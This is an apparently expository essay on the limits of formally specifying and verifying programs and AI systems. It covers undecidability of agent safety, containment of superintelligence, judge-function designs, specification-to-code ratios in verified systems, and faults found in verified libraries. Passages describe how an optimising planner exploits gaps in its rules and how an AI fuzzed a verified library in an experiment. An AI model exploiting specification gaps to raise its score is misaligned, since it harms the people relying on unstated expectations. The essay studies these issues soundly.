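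Pérez-Acle proves that whether certificates can exist for every case depends on the kind of law.

| Law | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A violation of the first law, like any breach of a prohibition, happens at a definite step. No single step can establish compliance, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps may open it on the next one.

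Confidentiality is harder to check. Two reports that have matched so far may still differ later. If one report contains a line that the other lacks, the second run may have stopped or may just be slow, and a finite amount of watching can't always show which. The duty to answer is violated if a customer waits forever, and complying with it requires answering each of infinitely many possible customers.

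Pérez-Acle also proves that, for laws about visible behaviour, evidence can confirm every member of a group of programs exactly when two conditions hold. Each member must produce a finite record of events that shows it belongs, whatever it does afterwards, and a machine must be able to list the records that count. He suggests writing requirements in this form where possible, for example "publish a signed statement before acting". A program that does this has met the requirement permanently, but it may still behave badly afterwards.

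The idle program, which never does anything visible, is also a problem here. Every law must either permit or forbid it, and evidence can't confirm that every program on that side of the law belongs there, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

### Longer rulebooks and time limits

A rulebook of permitted programs is sound if it never certifies a program that breaks the law. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out a compliant program of n + c bits, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rulebook. He demonstrated this with four simple rulebooks, 64 to 409 characters long, for the law about the safe. In each case, the omitted program was 938 to 949 characters longer than the rulebook.

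Even with the missing program added, the rulebook still leaves out another. This differs from the bound on how short a specification can be, because here the law stays one line long and only the rulebook for certifying programs grows. A gatekeeper with a sound rulebook will refuse some harmless programs or keep them waiting, but it won't admit a dangerous one.

A time limit makes all three laws decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always give the right answer. If programs may run for at most T steps and have a fixed number of customers, the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and watch what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long, up to a constant factor, on some very short programs. Reading the code in advance therefore can't always be much faster than running it in a sealed test environment. A checker that is much faster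 on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

Real computers have limited memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and after that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and begun to repeat. But 100 bits can store only about a dozen letters, and going through 2¹⁰⁰ states at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

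Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, obtain similar results for AI agents. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly runs programs on a computer and reads the results. No algorithm can determine for every such agent whether it will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. Any method that never certifies an unsafe agent will fail to certify some safe agent.

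The question becomes decidable if a machine can recognise the dangerous programs and there are limits on how many entries the agent can read at once, how large each entry can be and how long each program can run. Removing any one of these limits makes the question undecidable again. Even with all three limits, a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to try every possible context. If the agent reads the last 20 entries and each entry is a single digit, there are more than 10²⁰ contexts.

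Access to the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty. Franco and Gershenson prove that the limited problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for such problems. This result is about the worst case, and some agents are much easier to check.

### How often the problem arises

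To find out how common the difficult programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% opened the safe, and at every length at least half of those did so within six steps. Among the 24-instruction programs that opened it, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, while a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

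At each length, the confidentiality test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, and running it for longer didn't fix this kind of mistake. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare among ordinary programs and arises mainly when somebody writes a program to defeat the gatekeeper. The simulations support this for one simple programming language, but results for others vary. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* gives a fast algorithm that settles the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. About 13.5% of large programs in that setting are easy because they contain no way to stop. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay prove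 that, under an assumed distribution of running times, one can calculate a time after which a random program still running will almost certainly never stop.

Valmari shows that such figures depend heavily on the programming language. He describes an artificial version of C++ in which a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, yet nearly all programs written in it are trivial to check because they stop at once. He proves that for many other languages, the share of hard cases never shrinks to zero.

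None of these figures is an estimate of how often a real gatekeeper would fail. Programmers don't write random instructions, and they usually want other people to understand their code. An attacker wants the code to be hard to understand and would look for the programs that random sampling almost never finds.

### Exact laws without a checking procedure

The law about the safe is short and exact: for every number t, the program has not opened the safe by step t. If this is what people want, the specification is complete. It lacks a checking procedure, as Pérez-Acle points out, and writing more laws wouldn't supply one.

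The rule against vehicles in the park has a different problem, which is that the people who made it never decided whether toy cars count. Even a computer that could solve the halting problem would not help with this.

A law can also be easy to check but wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in the language Lean. The formula should have required two primes that add up to a given even number. It instead subtracted the even number from the sum of the primes and checked that the result was zero. Because this subtraction never goes below zero, 3 and 3 passed for 20. The same pair passed for all 999,998 even numbers in a test but was right only for 6. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof because the formula as written was true.

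The impossibility theorems are therefore weak evidence for the view that people can't write down what they want. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people have already done so. Pérez-Acle's forbidden act is a specified event, which he notes isn't a model of harm. Franco and Gershenson take the dangerous program as given because they consider defining danger mainly an ethical and philosophical problem.

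Pérez-Acle proves that for any fixed language, some ways of dividing infinitely many programs into permitted and forbidden have no description. All the finite texts in a language can be put in a numbered list, but there are more such divisions than there are whole numbers. This counting argument gives no reason to think that any law people care about is among those that can't be written.

### Two arguments from information theory

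In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the much stronger claim that nobody can ever completely specify harm. In his argument, O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the classification before seeing the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young defines a "safety-capability ratio", I(O;I)/H(O), and treats a higher ratio as better alignment.

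Young's only theorem is that the mutual information I(O;I) is always less than the entropy H(O) when harm is external to the specification. It can't be greater, so he only needs to rule out equality. In a short proof sketch, he argues that because O is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. But this assumes that the specification must lack some information, which is what he needs to prove.

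Harm takes place in the world, outside the specification, but that alone doesn't prevent a specification from settling every case. Suppose there are eight equally likely situations and four are harmful, so the uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful, H(O), is 1 bit. A specification that correctly lists the four harmful situations removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information, I(O;I), is also 1 bit.

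The ratio is also a poor measure of safety. If a specification labeled the four harmful situations harmless and the other four harmful, a machine that obeyed it would do harm in all four harmful situations. The specification's ratio would still be 1, because anyone who knew the labels were reversed could recover the right answers.

Young also defines semantic entropy, which measures how much people vary in what they mean by a word. If half of them used "harm" only for physical injury and the other half included emotional distress, the word's semantic entropy would be 1 bit. He conjectures that for any concept with semantic entropy above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with it, no agent can fully trust its own criteria for it, and no finite learning process can capture it completely. He supports these three conjectures with arguments but doesn't prove them.

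The conjectures start from a real difficulty. In one of Young's examples, a medical system told to minimise harm has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, so no single specification can match everyone's view. But a hospital could choose one meaning of "harm" and write it down. Hart's point about undecided aims explains this difficulty better than the theorem does.

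Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, returns to checking. Each case x records an input, an AI system's output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. The complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system and any sufficiently large n, no proof exists of a statement with this form:

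"x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n."

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for arbitrarily large n, there were a proof that some specific x has K(x) > n, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A program could search through all proofs until it found one for a chosen n, then print the x in that proof. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, so K(x) can't be greater than n.

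The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that no such system can prove K(x) > n for any x once n is large enough. Joining an unprovable statement to any other statement with "and" produces another unprovable statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can certify that a case complies without proving anything about its complexity. If the policy is that a car never exceeds 50 km/h, a machine can check each speed in a log of a million, even if the log is so irregular that no short program could print it. For undecidable laws, Rice's theorem already rules out a complete verifier.

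Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of trying to describe all valid behaviour in advance. This is a sensible design, but his conclusion, if true, would undermine it, because a compliant case that the proof system couldn't certify would have no proof in that system to attach.

### Choosing programs that are easy to verify

The usual reply to the impossibility theorems is that nobody has to check every possible program. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made this reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), when the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared in a journal. The response compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers can study a particular program and write it so that it is easy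 to verify. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also observes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs", although it considers powerful AI impossible to contain.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change.

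CSER answers that even a very capable AI system doesn't need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out, so their behaviour isn't unpredictable in principle. This is a fair answer to the claim that safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible. It is less reassuring about current AI agents, many of which write and run their own code in general programming languages, so the restriction has to come from whatever decides which code may run.

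Pérez-Acle's admission theorem shows when such a restriction can work. Let Must be the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and May the set that it is allowed to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs that satisfies

Must ⊆ A ⊆ May.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every program in Must and none outside May exactly when some decidable set A contains Must and lies within May. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that a procedure can confirm each member of A. When Must and May are both the set of all safe programs, the gatekeeper faces the original impossible task. But if it can reject some safe programs, the task may be easy.

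For the law about the safe, the simplest choice of A is the set of programs whose text contains no instruction to open it. A computer can check this almost instantly. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs this rule would admit, using small machines for which the exact answer is known. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, so this crude rule rejects a larger share of safe programs than a gatekeeper has to.

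Linux already lets users load small extension programs into the core of the operating system only if a verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it can't find a proof. Proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend to physical machines, requires a program's supplier to find the proof.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, take the same approach to building AI systems. They prove that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given law, but they show how to construct infinitely many systems that always satisfy it. Engineers start with parts that provably satisfy the law and combine them only in ways that provably preserve compliance. The way the parts are combined matters because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as Franco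 and Gershenson show.

Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler design for any model that always stops. A judge function, which is the specification written as a program, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the output fails, the system returns a harmless default answer. The whole system therefore satisfies the specification, however complicated the model is. This guarantee can fail when the model runs repeatedly as an agent, because the loop may never stop and the judge checks only one output at a time. A fixed limit on the number of rounds ensures that the loop stops, but checking the actions in combination requires a judge for whole sequences. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty, even for single outputs, is defining the judge function.

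## How long specifications have been compared with the code

Gonzalez and others expect a complete specification to be about as long as the program. If they are right, the ratio of specification to code should approach one as the specification becomes more complete, at least where users see most of what the code does. People who want to prove only a few safety properties expect their laws to stay short however large the system becomes. Anyone who agrees with Hart should expect the specification to remain unfinished, because new cases will keep requiring new decisions. The theorems about checking don't imply anything about length, since even a one-line law can lack a checking procedure.

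Engineers have published enough line counts to test these predictions a little. Four things are easy to confuse in such figures: the length of the specification, the work of finding out what it should say, the length of the proof, and the assumptions the proof makes about hardware and surroundings. For a given system, one of these can be small while another is very large.

### The measured cases

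Sizes in the table are in lines. The seL4 microkernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives its sizes, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives its person-years. IronFleet is a pair of systems that run on several machines at once. IronRSL keeps identical copies of a service so that the service survives the loss of a machine, and IronKV spreads stored data across machines. CompCert is the verified C compiler. Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application, and *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) gives its figures. lf-lean is a textbook that AI systems translated from one proof language to another.

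| System | Specification | Code | Proof | Person-years | Left out of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 4,900 | 8,700 | 165,000 | 22.7 | Running time |
| IronFleet (2015) | 119, or 1,400 with everything a reader has to trust | 5,114 | 39,253 | 3.7 | Speed and memory use |
| CompCert (2009) | About 4,200 | About 5,900 | About 31,900 | 3 | Speed, and whether compiling succeeds |
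| Cedar (2024) | 1,673 | 11,579 | 5,714 | – | Reading the text of a rule, error messages |
| lf-lean (2026) | About 6,000 | About 25,000 | About 215,000 | 15 hours, plus building the tool | Whether the textbook is right |

The specification is 71% as long as the code for CompCert, 56% for seL4, 24% for lf-lean and 14% for Cedar. For IronFleet it is 27%, or 2% counting only the descriptions of what the two services do, which take 85 lines for IronRSL and 34 for IronKV. These descriptions are short because several machines should look like one machine to a client, so the specification doesn't mention lost messages or broken computers.

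Anyone relying on the IronFleet proofs has to trust much more than those 119 lines. The description of the network and the operating system takes 591 lines. The requirement that an IronRSL client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply takes another 167, about twice as many as the description of the service itself. Counting all of this raises the ratio of specification to code more than tenfold.

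Lines in different languages aren't really comparable either. When Klein and colleagues loaded seL4's C code into their theorem prover, it came to 15,000 lines, so in the same notation the specification is a third as long as the code, not more than half as long. CompCert's 71% is too high because it includes the definitions of all the languages the compiler uses internally, but a reader has to trust only the definitions of the source language and the final machine code.

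These ratios are all below one, as is the Djinnlang compiler's, at 87%. On these figures, the specification of a whole system is usually shorter than its code, but a one-page specification for thousands of lines of code usually leaves out a lot that the reader has to trust.

### How much the short specifications leave open

A low ratio is evidence against Gonzalez only if the specification is nearly complete. Cedar shows how large the difference can be. Its engineers wrote a simplified version of the engine in Lean, which is the 1,673 lines in the table. They also proved some much shorter laws about it. The main laws for decisions are:

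- If any rule that forbids the request applies, the engine denies it.
- If no rule that permits the request applies, the engine denies it.
- If the engine allows a request, some rule permitted it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.

An engine that denied every request would satisfy all four laws. Only the longer Lean version rules it out, because that version also determines when the engine must allow a request. The four laws may be enough for someone who worries only about intruders, but an application that locked out all its users would be useless.

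CompCert's main theorem, as stated in *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), has a similar gap. It covers only programs that the compiler reports compiling successfully, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. This is a reasonable choice, since users notice immediately when a compiler refuses to work but might not notice wrong machine code for years.

ShardStore, a component of Amazon's storage service S3, has more than 40,000 lines of code. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers wrote a simple reference model for each part and tested the real code against it. The real index, which records where each piece of data is, uses a complex structure on disk, while its model is an ordinary hash table in memory.

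The hash table is simple partly because it leaves out speed, disk errors and running out of space. The engineers then had to extend the models to define what data a crash may destroy, and write separate models for operations that overlap. They had no automated way to check crashes during overlapping operations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them.

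The best evidence of how much work it takes to close the last gaps in a specification comes from the seL4 kernel. Its specification covered every system call but left some choices open. This became a problem when Klein and colleagues wanted to prove that the kernel keeps secrets, because a kernel can leak a secret if the secret determines which of two allowed actions it takes. Ammann has the same worry about an AI system choosing among acceptable schedules. The team had to remove the choices that users could see and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The original specification had taken about four. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure includes the work on proofs, but it suggests that making a specification complete can take much more work than writing it in the first place.

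### Finding out what the specification should say

Those four person-months were less than 2% of the total effort on seL4, but the team had to revise the specification later because they didn't know everything it should include when they wrote it. While proving that a detailed design satisfied the specification, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these changes fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

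The team made more changes when it turned to the C code. Thirty-four of them added practical limits that users needed to know about, such as the largest number that can identify a region of memory. These limits were in the code but missing from the specification.

Nobody recorded the time spent deciding what the kernel should do separately from the time spent proving that it did it. The first proof took eight person-years, so deciding probably took between four months and a little over eight years of work. That range is too wide to show whether specifying the kernel was harder than programming it, which took 2.2 person-years including a prototype. It does show that counting a specification's lines, or the time taken to type them, can badly underestimate the work.

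Even after finishing a proof, the seL4 project still runs some tests on the verified code to check whether the specification matches people's expectations.

### The length of the proof

seL4 has about 19 lines of proof for each line of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the whole proof script would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. Proofs were the main expense in the older projects, so people sometimes cite their length as evidence that specifications are too expensive. But a long proof can establish a very short law.

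Some claims about long specifications include material that falls between specification and proof. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Local Success Does Not Compose* that thorough annotations produce specification code comparable in size to the program. These annotations are the conditions a programmer attaches to each function so that a verifier can check it. In the IronFleet figures, most such conditions count as proof because a user doesn't need to read them. Counting them as specification instead could be enough to make a system's tiny specification longer than its code.

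An early attempt to verify an operating system supports measuring the effort of specification separately from the effort of proof. In five person-years, the UCLA Secure Unix project of the late 1970s finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of the proofs about its code, according to Klein and colleagues. Proving was the harder part at that time.

AI has made proofs much faster to write. Lean's developers describe a 2026 project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who verified a safety checker for Move, a language for programs on blockchains. He and Anthropic's Claude produced 39,000 lines of formal definitions and proofs in 27 working days. He estimated that the work would have taken five or six months without AI. People still had to find the new proof strategies, and spent two days doing so for the rules on function calls.

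The same presentation includes lean-zip's round-trip theorem, which takes only four lines to state. AI can make such a law almost effortless to prove, but functions that never compress anything can still satisfy it.

seL4 is encouraging, up to a point, for people who want only a few safety properties. Proving that programs can't change data without permission, and that permissions can spread only within limits, took only 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long. They could prove these short properties from a longer specification, which was still much simpler than the code, because they had already spent about 20 person-years proving that the code satisfied it.

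### Assumptions that nobody counts as lines

The assumption that the hardware works correctly can be stated in one short sentence, but it covers a processor that may be far more complicated than the program. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware, the compiler and 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. It covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the kernel.

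Klein and colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler by checking the machine code it produced, which took about two person-years. They found no serious errors, but their definition of C differed from the compiler's in several small ways. Chlipala hopes to catch such differences between layers by verifying a whole stack together.

IronFleet depends on Windows, the Dafny verifier and the software that runs its compiled code. Its proofs allow the network to lose, delay or duplicate messages, but not to alter them or forge the sender's address. Its designers could drop the assumption about forgery by adding a model of cryptography, but users would then have more lines to trust.

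Omissions also shorten a specification. The seL4 specification sets no limit on how long the kernel may take to respond, so the original kernel satisfied it even though its worst possible delay, when engineers first calculated it, was around one second. A delay that long could be disastrous in a medical device. The engineers redesigned parts of the kernel, and the calculated limit for responding to an interrupt fell to 481 microseconds.

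For an AI system, the comparison should also count the world model. If the system's effects depend on how people react to it, the model could be longer than the laws and much harder to check.

### Why a language can need a book and a program only a page

In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala contrasts the book-length definition of a popular programming language with a one-page description of a small but important program. The lengths seem backwards, since the program does something useful and the language does nothing by itself.

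A language definition is longer than the specification of a single program because it has to cover every program anybody could write in the language. It needs a rule for each kind of instruction, and the rules have to work together in any combination, even ones no sensible programmer would use. CompCert's definition of its version of C takes 1,100 lines, and each of its internal languages takes 300 to 600. The specification of IronKV's service takes only 34, because the service only stores and returns data.

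A compiler's specification can be short or long, depending on whether it includes the definition of the source language. Slides from GDR GPL, a French research network on software, describe compilers as complicated programs with a rather simple specification, which is that the machine code must behave as the source program prescribes. That law takes one sentence, but it has no exact meaning until someone defines what every source program does. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on the C compiler CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that a realistic definition of C was one of the first challenges.

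Even a book-length language definition can deliberately leave cases open. Compilers rearrange programs to speed them up, and whether a change is safe can depend on behaviour that no algorithm can always predict. Languages such as C therefore allow anything to happen after certain programming mistakes. The compiler doesn't have to detect these mistakes, but programmers have to avoid them.

Whether a specification's length should include the book that defines the programming language depends on what engineers have verified. Unless they verify the whole stack together, as Chlipala does, the language definition is part of the trusted base of every program written in that language. Thousands of programs can share one definition, so each program's share of its length may be small.

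A general-purpose AI assistant resembles a language more than a program in this respect. Its users can ask for almost anything, in any combination, so a complete specification has to cover requests that nobody has thought of. An AI system that controls one pump is more like IronKV. The ratios for kernels and storage systems are therefore probably a better guide to the pump controller than to the assistant.

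### One definition for 1,276 statements

Some tasks need very little new specification because an existing text already determines what is correct. The clearest example is in *lf-lean* (2026), for which the software-verification company Theorem had AI systems translate the 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from the proof language Rocq into Lean. The statements total about 6,000 lines, and most depend on earlier ones.

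People wrote one general definition of a correct translation. For each statement, the process then ran as follows:

1. A tool combined the definition with the original statement to produce the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI system wrote a translation in Lean.
3. Another program converted the translation back into Rocq.
4. The AI system proved that the converted version was equivalent to the original.
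5. A checker accepted the translation only if the proof was valid and used no unapproved assumptions.

The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Strict equality is too strong, because Rocq treats two identical definitions of a data type in different files as different types. Mathematicians often use isomorphism instead. Two types A and B are isomorphic if there are functions to: A → B and from: B → A such that

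from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b

for every a in A and b in B. This works for data but is much too weak for statements. In Lean, all proofs of the same statement count as equal, so any two true statements are isomorphic. "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct", provided the compiler really was correct.

Theorem therefore required the parts of a statement, as well as the whole, to correspond to their translations. If the original applies an operation F to A and B, the translation must apply some F′ to their counterparts A′ and B′. F and F′ must also give equivalent results whenever their inputs are equivalent, so a translator cannot choose an F′ that works only for A and B.

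The checker also needs a rule to reject translations that fill in a textbook's missing details inconsistently. For example, a textbook can assume that real numbers exist and have certain properties without constructing them. A translator could define the real numbers as an empty set while keeping the assumption that some exist. It could then use this contradiction to prove anything, including that all its translations were correct.

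The AI systems translated 1,237 statements without help. Six very difficult statements held up the remaining 33, so people spent about 15 hours solving the six by hand, and the AI systems then completed the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI, and that AI made the verification more than 350 times as fast.

That figure is rough. It leaves out building the tool and writing the definition, which is the work that matters most here. The estimate for doing the proofs by hand uses a historical rate of 2,558 lines of verified program per person-year. Applied to the textbook's 6,000 lines, this gives about 2.3 years, close to Theorem's figure of 2.5. But Theorem says the rate applies to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would give 84 years.

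lf-lean shows that the human work of specifying doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks. It doesn't show that a short text can specify complicated behaviour. Each theorem consists of the general definition plus an original statement, and somebody had already written the 6,000 lines of statements. The lower bound on the length of specifications therefore still holds. If the textbook contains a mistake, a correct translation will contain it too.

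The same method could work for making a program faster or reorganising its code, since the old program determines what the new one should do. Theorem argues that much of the work on large programs is of this kind. This is plausible, but the company gives no measurements. Behaviour that no existing program has would still need a new specification.

### The systems people choose to verify

None of these projects picked its subject at random. The table includes a compiler and a microkernel, both on Dodds's list of software with good specifications. Theorem chose translation partly because it is the simplest kind of change that preserves a program's meaning.

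Engineers also choose which parts of a system to specify. Cedar's parser, which reads the text of a rule, has 4,114 lines of code and no formal model. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Lean lacked a suitable library and that it was unclear what they could prove about such a model. If they had specified the parser too, Cedar's ratio of specification to code might have been quite different.

The designers of seL4 moved decisions about allocating memory from the kernel to ordinary programs, so they had to prove only that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly, not that the decisions are sensible. This is good engineering, but it also means that the system they measured excludes the part that is harder to specify.

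The choice of systems can also bias the ratio upwards. Engineers keep verified programs small to make the proofs manageable. IronFleet lacks some features of comparable commercial systems, and IronRSL's maximum speed was less than half that of an unverified competitor. A faster version could have much more code with the same specification, which would lower the ratio.

Failed attempts, such as Galois's work on PDF, rarely appear in such tables because they have no accepted specification to measure. A text like Symphony's, which was too short to work reliably, would give a misleadingly low ratio. The published ratios show that some useful systems have specifications much shorter than their code. They are weak evidence about the average program, and probably weaker evidence about an AI assistant.

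### A measurement that could settle it

A fair test would choose the programs before anyone knew how hard they were to specify. Researchers could draw 50 at random from a list of widely used software, including browsers and payroll systems, and report every one, even if the specification failed. For each program:

1. Two teams would write formal specifications separately, from interviews with users rather than from the code.
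2. Both teams would record the time they spent deciding what the program should do, separately from writing and proof.
3. AI systems would search for behaviours that a specification allows but users reject, and for behaviours that users want but it forbids.
4. The teams would correct these faults and repeat the search, recording the length of the specification each time.

The researchers would count everything a user has to trust, including definitions and models of the surroundings. They would also write the specification and the code in the same notation and compress both files, so that wordiness didn't affect the result.

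Gonzalez would be right about that program if the specification kept growing until it was about as long as the code, and wrong if it stopped growing at a tenth of that length while the search found almost no new faults. The researchers could repeat the count for faults that could cause serious harm, to find out whether a short safety specification is enough even where a complete one is long.

The two teams' specifications would also test Hart's explanation. If users agreed about each disputed behaviour once they saw it, the teams would only have needed more time. If users kept disagreeing, neither team could finish until someone had the authority to decide.

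## Failures that the specification allowed

A gap in a specification does harm only if a system does something unwanted that the gap allows. The law that a sorted list must be in order allows a program to return an empty list, but hardly any programmer would write that by accident. If systems almost never did the unwanted things their laws allow, people could leave most gaps open. Whether that is safe depends on how a system chooses among the allowed behaviours.

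### Chance and search

Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 possible routes for a van, and all of them satisfy its laws about speed limits and arriving before noon. One route crosses a school playground, which nobody thought to forbid. A planner that picks routes at random will use that route about once in 1,000 trips, but a planner that always picks the fastest route will use it on every trip if it is the fastest, even by a second.

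More generally, let Good be the allowed behaviours that people want and Bad the allowed behaviours they don't want. Leaving ties aside, a perfect search for the highest score picks a bad behaviour exactly when

highest score in Bad > highest score in Good.

The number of bad behaviours doesn't appear in this condition. Making them rarer helps only if it removes the ones with the best scores.

Searching can also make a gap less dangerous. If the playground route is slow, the planner never uses it, which is better than picking at random. If speed has nothing to do with which route is harmful, the fastest route has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being the harmful one as any other. Searching makes a gap more dangerous when breaking an unwritten law improves the score. This is common because most laws take some time, money or effort to obey, as when driving round a playground takes longer than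 driving across it.

Real searches are usually imperfect. If the planner draws n routes at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the fastest, the chance that it finds the playground is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A planner could therefore pass a short trial and become dangerous on a faster computer, with no change in its laws.

People also search for gaps in a specification. An attacker sends a program inputs that no ordinary user would send, looking for those that do the most damage. Verified software that people have tried hard to break is therefore a good place to learn which gaps matter.

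### Faults in verified software

In an April 2026 experiment described on kirancodes.me, Claude attacked lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents had verified in Lean. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered files, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known faults in an older compression library. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults elsewhere.

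One failure was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and sums past that limit start again from zero, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. A program reading a file into that space then wrote past the end of it, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a computer. A 156-byte ZIP file could cause this by giving a false size. Only the 24 largest sizes trigger the overflow, about one in 770 quadrillion of all 64-bit numbers, but people looking for this sort of error try the largest numbers early.

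The other fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser used the size given in the header without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. A law that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have prevented the crash and kept the malicious file from reaching the fault in the runtime.

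Part of the specification was wrong in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library implements ML-KEM, an American standard for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and a later step expands them. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder, so here the program should add 2ᵈ⁻¹.

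Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported in February 2026 that the formal specification added the wrong constant, 1,664, when expanding compressed values. That constant is correct for compressing, where the divisor is 3,329, and had apparently been copied from there. With d = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 and 1 to 2,496, instead of 0 and 1,665.

The code used the right constant. A proof that the code matched the specification would have failed, but the project's build settings made the proof checker accept that step without checking it. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, found a second error in the encryption part of the specification. It also found a supposedly proved statement that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped that proof too, because it was in a group of slow proofs.

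Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had published *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) earlier the same day in response to previous bug reports, so it doesn't address the wrong constant. He wrote that the recent bugs were in unverified code and that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He added that libcrux was a young library, only partly verified, and that users also had to trust the compiler and the verification tools. He said he would be very interested to hear of a bug that verification should have caught.

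The statement also describes HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. These errors are stronger evidence that wrong laws matter than the libcrux constant is, because the verified code in HACL* had apparently followed the wrong law. Faults in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code were more common than errors in the specifications.

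In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counted 13 faults in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi did the study at Symbolic Software, which has been in open dispute with Cryspen, but the rounding error is easy to check by hand. Symbolic Software (2026) later ran 129 tests on 15 widely used implementations of post-quantum cryptography, and libcrux passed. The wrong constant doesn't seem to have made the working code unsafe.

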